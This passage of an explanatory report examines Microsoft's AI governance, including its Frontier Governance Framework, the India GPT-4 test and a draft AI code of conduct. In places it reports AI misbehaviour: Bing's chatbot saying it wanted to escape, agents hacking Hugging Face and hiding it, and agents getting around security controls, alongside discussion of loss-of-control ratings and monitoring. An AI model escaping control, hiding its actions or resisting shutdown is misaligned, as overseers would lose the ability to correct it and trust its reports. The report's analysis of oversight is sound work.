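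This structure lets Microsoft add a rule for a new technology without rewriting the whole Standard. It also makes the rules harder for outsiders to track, because the company plans to update them regularly and its 2026 report only summarises them. The individual requirements of version 2 are public, but the report does not show which of them have become stricter or looser.

### Who is accountable

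Product teams do the assessments and tests. A network of Responsible AI champions, which Microsoft started in 2020, helps them apply the rules day to day, and a leader in each division makes sure policy changes take effect. Corporate vice presidents, who rank above the division leaders, answer for their groups' compliance and sit on the Responsible AI Council. Brad Smith and Chief Technology Officer Kevin Scott lead the council's quarterly meetings. The programme's leaders also report to the board of directors through its Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee.

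Under this arrangement, the people accountable for the rules have the power to enforce them. A vice president who runs a product group can delay a launch or assign more engineers to a safety problem, neither of which Aether could do. But the same executives are also responsible for getting products out. Scott, one of the two people at the top of the oversight structure, is also the executive vice president for AI, so he has a direct interest in the success of what he oversees. The board committee faces less of that pressure, but it depends largely on what the company's own staff report to it.

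Neither Aether nor Horvitz is part of this chain. The 2025 report's account of governance mentions Aether once, as one of several teams with "critical functions" in finding, measuring and managing risks. It names Nadella, Smith and Scott but not Horvitz. The 2026 report mentions neither Aether nor Horvitz.

The reports leave out Aether, which shows that Microsoft can now explain publicly how it governs AI without mentioning the committee that started the work. This does not establish that Aether has closed or that Horvitz has lost influence, since the reports describe the programme that Crampton runs and could easily leave out advice to senior executives. They do not list the council's members either.

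### The Ethics and Society layoffs

In March 2023 the technology newsletter *Platformer* reported that Microsoft had laid off its entire Ethics and Society team as part of 10,000 job cuts across the company. The team was separate from Aether and the Office of Responsible AI. Its members helped product designers work out what the principles meant for particular features. It had about 30 people in 2020, but a reorganisation in October 2022 had reduced it to around seven.

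*Platformer* obtained a recording of a meeting about that reorganisation, in which John Montgomery, a corporate vice president, told the team that Scott and Nadella were putting heavy pressure on staff to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly. The recording is unusually direct evidence of the conflict built into the council, because Scott was also one of the executives responsible for overseeing the company's AI safeguards.

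Microsoft replied that over six years it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI in its product teams and in the office. That May, Crampton put the total at nearly 350, of whom 129 did the work full-time. Given these figures, it is hard to argue that Microsoft had abandoned responsible AI, but they do not show that anyone took over the team's work. Former members told *Platformer* that product staff often did not know how to apply the principles they received from the office, and that the team's job had been to show them.

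The newsletter also described a memo in which the team warned that Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from text, could harm artists by copying their styles. A former employee said Microsoft began testing the tool in some countries without adopting the team's proposed remedies. Microsoft said it had changed the product in response to the concerns.

### Shane Jones's complaint

A year later Shane Jones, an engineer at Microsoft, complained to the US Federal Trade Commission about the same tool, by then called Copilot Designer. He had tested it in his own time and found that it could produce disturbing images, including teenagers with assault rifles and sexualised pictures of women in violent scenes. CNBC reported in March 2024 that Jones had raised the problem internally in December and that Microsoft had referred him to OpenAI, whose DALL-E 3 model powered the tool. When he published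 an open letter asking OpenAI to withdraw the model, Microsoft's lawyers told him to take the letter down.

Jones then wrote to the commission's chair, Lina Khan, and to Microsoft's board. He wanted the company to withdraw the tool until it had better safeguards, or at least to warn users and change its age rating. He also asked the board's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee to order an independent review of how Microsoft handled reports of AI incidents. His complaint was therefore about accountability as well as the pictures, since Microsoft had sent an employee to its supplier when he reported a problem with a Microsoft product.

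Microsoft said that it was committed to addressing employees' concerns and appreciated their testing. It also said that it had internal channels for investigating such problems and had encouraged Jones to use them. Within days of CNBC's report, Microsoft blocked some of the prompts it mentioned. CNBC found that others still worked and that a request for a car accident could produce gory images.

That finding is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's 2025 report, which said that every AI incident in 2024 had involved malicious use and that none had come from malfunctions or "benign use". A person who asks for a picture of a car accident is not necessarily trying to defeat a safeguard. Both accounts can be true only if Microsoft either did not count the images Jones reported as an incident or regarded his testing as an attack.

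Microsoft has since expanded its reporting channels, updating its whistleblower policy to cover AI concerns. Its security response centre received over 11,000 submissions in 2025, of which more than 600 became full AI safety or security cases. Its testing of image generators now also covers ordinary requests of the kind that worried Jones. Microsoft says a team tested MAI-Image-1, one of its own models, first without filters, then with them, and then against hostile prompts and a public benchmark. In a final check on child safety, the team found that a harmless request for people jumping on a trampoline could produce pictures of children the user had not asked for. The team made the filter more sensitive and accepted that it would also block some innocent images. For the next version, now part of Bing Image Creator, staff examined more than 2,000 generated images by hand and found what the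 company calls a "very small number" of potentially harmful ones. The company does not give the figure.

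## Rules for the most capable models, from 2022

The Responsible AI Standard and the sensitive use reviews start from a product and its uses. For frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, Microsoft also needed ways to examine the models themselves. Aether made an early attempt through studies, which it could use to advise on a release but not to block one.

### Aether's Laser studies

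In what Aether calls a Laser study, experts from across Microsoft spend weeks to months examining one emerging technology and report to senior leadership. These studies have examined what a model can do, identified behaviour that could be damaging, and recommended safeguards, longer-term research and continuing review. According to Eric Horvitz's website, two influential studies looked at pre-release versions of GitHub Copilot, which writes code for programmers, and GPT-4, the OpenAI language model that Microsoft later built into its Bing search engine. The product teams for both received guidance months before general release.

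Horvitz gives no specific finding from either study and names no feature or launch date that changed because of them. The launch of Bing's chatbot in February 2023 is a reason not to assume the studies had much effect. According to Fortune (2023), the chatbot told Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, that it wanted to escape the search engine and was in love with him. Warren, in *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about Bing's bizarre AI responses*, relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had advised Microsoft to move slowly in adding GPT-4 to Bing.

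It is unclear whether the Laser study predicted this behaviour. Microsoft released the chatbot in stages and later listed a limit on conversation length among its safeguards, but no public evidence links either measure to Aether.

### The Deployment Safety Board and the India test

GPT-4 was also subject to the Deployment Safety Board, a more formal body that Microsoft ran jointly with OpenAI. Microsoft (2023) described the board to the British government that October. The two companies had agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that crossed one needed a review before its first release or its use in a product. Their teams documented how they had identified, measured and reduced the risks, including by attacking the model and, where appropriate, having outsiders test it. Microsoft then ran its own safety review of the finished product. Microsoft said the companies had set up the board's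 processes in 2021, before any law required them, and had used them on several models, including GPT-4.

In June 2024, the *New York Times* reported a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, that Microsoft had quietly begun testing a new version of Bing in India in 2022 (Roose, 2024). Some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Kokotajlo had heard that Microsoft did not get the board's approval first. He said the board found out through reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider release.

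Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw denied that the tests had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. After the article appeared, he reversed himself and said Bing had run "a small flight", a limited test on real users, that mixed in results from an early version of what became GPT-4. He said the board had not reviewed the test beforehand but had approved it later.

The denial still appears in syndicated copies of the first version, such as the NZ Herald's. It resembles Microsoft's February 2023 statement to Semafor that its chat tests in India dated from late 2020 and used "earlier models".

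In April 2026 the *New Yorker* added details, which Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. A member of OpenAI's board of directors, Tasha McCauley, learned of it informally after a board meeting at which chief executive Sam Altman had not mentioned it. (Madhyamam dates Microsoft's confirmation to 2026, but it came in 2024.)

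The central fact is well established, because Microsoft confirmed it after first denying it. The claim that the safety board did nothing afterwards rests mostly on Kokotajlo's account, although another former OpenAI researcher, Jacob Hilton, told the *New Yorker* that the incident was "kind of completely ignored". A small test of an early model may have posed little danger, but it exposed the public to an unreleased model, a step the board existed to control.

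OpenAI's own executives may not have treated the joint safety board's review as binding either. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from Keach Hagey's book on OpenAI, reports that Altman told the company's directors in winter 2022 that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. Particle News' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review* reports that in 2026 jurors in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI watched a deposition in which Murati, the company's former chief technology officer, said Altman had not been truthful about whether a new model needed the safety board's review. In both accounts, the safety board depended on executives who wanted to release a model to submit it for review and report the outcome honestly.

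It is unclear whether the board still exists. Microsoft described it in the present tense in 2023, and Shaw still referred to it in June 2024. However, he said that a "predecessor" had approved the early-2023 release of GPT-4, which is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's statement that the board's processes dated from 2021, unless the companies later reorganised it. Microsoft's current policy on frontier models does not mention the board, but this does not prove that the companies dissolved it, because the policy mainly concerns models Microsoft develops itself, while the board reviewed OpenAI's.

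### How the Frontier Governance Framework works

That policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, grew out of voluntary safety commitments that Microsoft and fifteen other AI developers made in May 2024 with the support of several governments. Microsoft published it in February 2025 and revised it a year later.

At first Microsoft had few models of its own to apply the rules to. Fortune (2025) reported that its agreement with OpenAI had limited how large a model it could train and barred it from pursuing artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do anything a person can. After those terms changed, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs the Microsoft AI unit, formed a team in November 2025 to build what he calls "humanist superintelligence". The unit has since announced MAI-Thinking-1, which TechRadar describes as Microsoft's first reasoning model.

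The framework tracks five dangerous capabilities. A model might help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or carry out destructive cyberattacks. It might do expert-level work without supervision, escape human control, or manipulate people on a large scale. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out the following procedure:

1. Microsoft determines whether the framework covers the model. It covers any model subject to the frontier-model rules of the EU's AI Act, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act or New York's RAISE Act. It also covers models that Microsoft fine-tunes, or trains further, using more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. These can include other companies' models.
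2. Staff run an early-warning check, using benchmarks (standard tests) of general abilities such as scientific reasoning, planning and software engineering. They do this during the main training run, after it, after the later training that refines the model, and before release. They repeat the check at least every six months.
3. If the model shows frontier ability, staff test for the dangerous capabilities themselves. They try to draw out everything the model can do, for example by fine-tuning it or connecting it to tools, because an attacker could do the same. They may also consider how much it adds to what people can already get elsewhere, including from freely downloadable models.
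4. Staff rate the model low, medium, high or critical for each capability. Microsoft can release a model rated low or medium with ordinary safeguards.
5. If a rating is high or critical, Microsoft adds protections and tests the model again. It may train the model to refuse dangerous requests, watch for abuse, or release it first to a small group of trusted users. It also tightens security so that nobody can steal the model. If these measures cannot bring the risk down to medium or below, Microsoft must pause both development and deployment until better ones exist.
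6. The executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision. They receive a written case that the risk is medium or lower, that the model's benefits outweigh what remains, and that Microsoft can release it securely.

The promise to pause development is the strongest part, because a dangerous model can cause harm before its release if someone steals it or staff use it internally. Microsoft acknowledges that current security practices are not good enough for a model rated critical.

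### Rating a model's autonomy

The scale for advanced autonomy shows how much the ratings depend on judgement.

| Rating | What the model can do without supervision |
|---|---|
| Low | A few basic tasks, including software work that takes a person less than an hour |
| Medium | More complex tasks, including software work worth a few hours of human labour, but a person must step in when complex errors arise or conditions change |
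| High | A range of general tasks worth several days of human labour, while correcting its own complex errors, or the vast majority of coding at an expert's level |
| Critical | The whole process of AI research and development, at a fraction of the cost of human labour |

A coding agent that could, for example, work alone for three days and recover when its plan fails would rate high on Microsoft's scale if it could do the same with other kinds of work. An agent that can only write code would also rate high if it handled nearly all coding work as well as an expert. An agent that could take over AI research entirely would rate critical, because it could speed up the development of still more capable models. The scale has no definite test for cases between these levels. Microsoft says it prefers descriptions to numbers because they are more flexible while the science is at an early stage.

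The rule that Microsoft must reduce the risk to medium is also hard to apply to autonomy. A model can learn to refuse questions about nerve agents and remain useful to almost everyone. But customers would buy a coding agent because it can work alone for days, and training it to stop after a few hours would remove that ability. Microsoft could instead keep the ability and restrict the product, for example by requiring a person's approval at set points. The framework allows assessors to consider such measures, but it does not explain when they would justify lowering a high rating to medium. As models become more autonomous, the decision whether to lower a rating may matter more than the original rating.

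### What Microsoft changed in 2026

The February 2026 revision added loss of control and harmful manipulation to the list of dangerous capabilities. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model after its release. Microsoft has not published thresholds for either capability, and says it is still researching how to test for them before release and how much risk to accept.

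Other changes loosened the schedule. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) required staff to repeat the deeper tests at least every six months. Now they repeat them only when something significantly changes a released model's risk, such as new access that lets customers fine-tune it. Microsoft also reviews the framework every twelve months instead of every six. The company attributes these changes to new regulations and emerging industry practice. Less frequent testing may save wasted effort, but it could also miss new ways that users find to exploit an unchanged model. The six-monthly benchmark check may not catch these either, because it measures general ability.

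The original version covered any model that Microsoft expected to have frontier capabilities and any trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The revision ties coverage mainly to the law, so outsiders can tell more reliably which models should be covered. But Microsoft also dropped its definition of "frontier capabilities", even though a model that shows them still goes on to the deeper tests. The old definition required a model to be significantly better than the best existing models in one general ability, or to exceed frontier performance in most of them. A model that only matched its rivals could therefore have missed the deeper tests while being just as dangerous. Without any definition, however, outsiders cannot tell what results now trigger the deeper tests.

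The revision also omits automated checks of a model's written reasoning, which the first version gave as an example of monitoring, though Microsoft may still use them. The new version adds a benchmark check after the later stages of training and a promise to publish important revisions within 30 days. Staff independent of the model's developers now decide whether to involve outside experts.

### Early warnings and final decisions

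Microsoft's early-warning benchmarks must be hard enough that the best models typically score below 70 percent. This makes sense because if every leading model scores 95 percent on a test, the test cannot show which is more capable. But the rule means that Microsoft has to keep replacing its tests as models improve. A benchmark suitable for one check may no longer qualify six months later, and a score on its replacement would not be directly comparable. If models improve faster than new tests appear, Microsoft will have few valid warnings just when models are gaining abilities fastest, and the framework has no fallback for that situation.

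The benchmarks are also an indirect guide to dangerous capabilities, because a model that reasons well about chemistry may or may not help someone make a weapon. Microsoft concedes this and plans to screen directly for those capabilities as better tests appear.

Microsoft executives not named in the framework make the final decision. They are probably among the leaders of the Responsible AI Council, some of whom are also responsible for releasing products. Outside evaluators sometimes test a model themselves and sometimes only review Microsoft's testing, and none can veto a release. The Deployment Safety Board had failings, but it did involve a second company.

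Internal audit, the board of directors and the company's existing reporting channels provide some check on the executives. Microsoft also promises to publish each model's risk classification and relevant test results, except for dangerous or commercially sensitive information.

MAI-Thinking-1 is a good test of that promise. Microsoft advertises the model's top results on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, and advanced software engineering is one of the abilities covered by the early-warning check. Readers could learn little from a rating unless Microsoft also disclosed which tests it ran, how hard it tried to draw out the model's abilities, and whether it rated the model before or after adding safeguards.

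### The Humanist AI Code of Conduct

On 14 September 2026 Suleyman's unit published a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*. The code covers how the company's own models should behave, whereas the framework governs whether Microsoft may release a model. The draft runs to 37 pages and should guide development from 2027, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026).

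Reuters' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) reports that the models must never resist correction or shutdown and must communicate in ways people can understand. Bishop adds in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (2026) that they may not hide their reasoning. A model must also count any breach of the code as a failure, so an agent that finishes a job by getting around a security control has failed even if the customer got the result.

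Suleyman told Reuters that the code was a kind of constitution for future models, and that Microsoft would use it in training after six weeks of public consultation. Some questions were still open, including how a model should treat a user in a sensitive state. To explain the urgency, he cited a July incident in which roughly 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and at times tried to hide what they had done.

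The draft also describes Microsoft's models as "not conscious" and rejects the idea that they might deserve welfare or rights. Anthropic, by contrast, says in the constitution for its Claude models that it is "deeply uncertain" about whether Claude can have moral status.

The code and the framework both bear on loss of control. The code prohibits a model from resisting shutdown, but training a model on a rule does not guarantee that it will follow the rule, especially in situations its training did not cover. Checking whether it does falls under the framework, which has no published threshold for this. For now, Microsoft has described the behaviour it wants in more detail than the evidence it would require before release.

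### Horvitz's views on frontier risk

The framework does not name Horvitz, and no public document shows that he helped write it. It requires Natasha Crampton, the Chief Responsible AI Officer, to review changes. It also credits unnamed internal and external experts with advice on which capabilities to track. Horvitz could well be one of them, since his website describes frontier questions as Aether's main work now.

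Horvitz's public statements are easier to trace. In *A Moment in Time for AI* (2024), he wrote that the capabilities of neural networks, the kind of model behind modern AI, were "emerging faster than our understanding of their underlying principles". In a February talk, he said he expected it to take decades to understand AI's full effects on society (The Stanford Daily, *Microsoft CSO calls for AI governance, foresees changes to human existence*, 2026).

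Horvitz's view of regulation differs from the one press reports attribute to Microsoft. In June 2025, while Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws, the *Guardian* reported that he had told a meeting of AI researchers that going without regulation would hold the field back. He argued that guidance and reliability controls could speed up progress. The *Financial Times* had reported that lobbyists for Microsoft and other large technology companies were urging the Senate to pass the ban. The Senate removed the ban from the bill that July.

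Microsoft's reported lobbying does not necessarily contradict its earlier statements. In its 2023 submission to the British government, Microsoft supported an internationally coordinated licensing system for frontier models, and a company can want strict national or international rules without wanting fifty different state ones. But the ban would probably have blocked California's and New York's laws. Microsoft cites both among its reasons for the 2026 revision, and they now help determine which models it must test.

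In a 2026 article in *Science*, Horvitz and the computer scientist Robert West argued that the time left to understand AI is running short, according to *Researchers warn advanced AI agents are quietly creating a knowledge gap* (Udinmwen, 2026). They give two reasons. AI systems increasingly help to design other AI systems, so people may do less of the work that once taught them how the technology functioned. AI is also getting better at understanding people while people's understanding of AI falls behind.

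Microsoft's framework relies on the science of evaluation maturing in time to fill the framework's gaps, including the missing thresholds for loss of control and manipulation. Horvitz and West give reasons to think that this work could become harder the longer it takes, a risk the framework does not take into account. They worry most about systems that people cannot direct and systems that understand people well enough to manipulate them, which are the dangers the two missing thresholds would cover.
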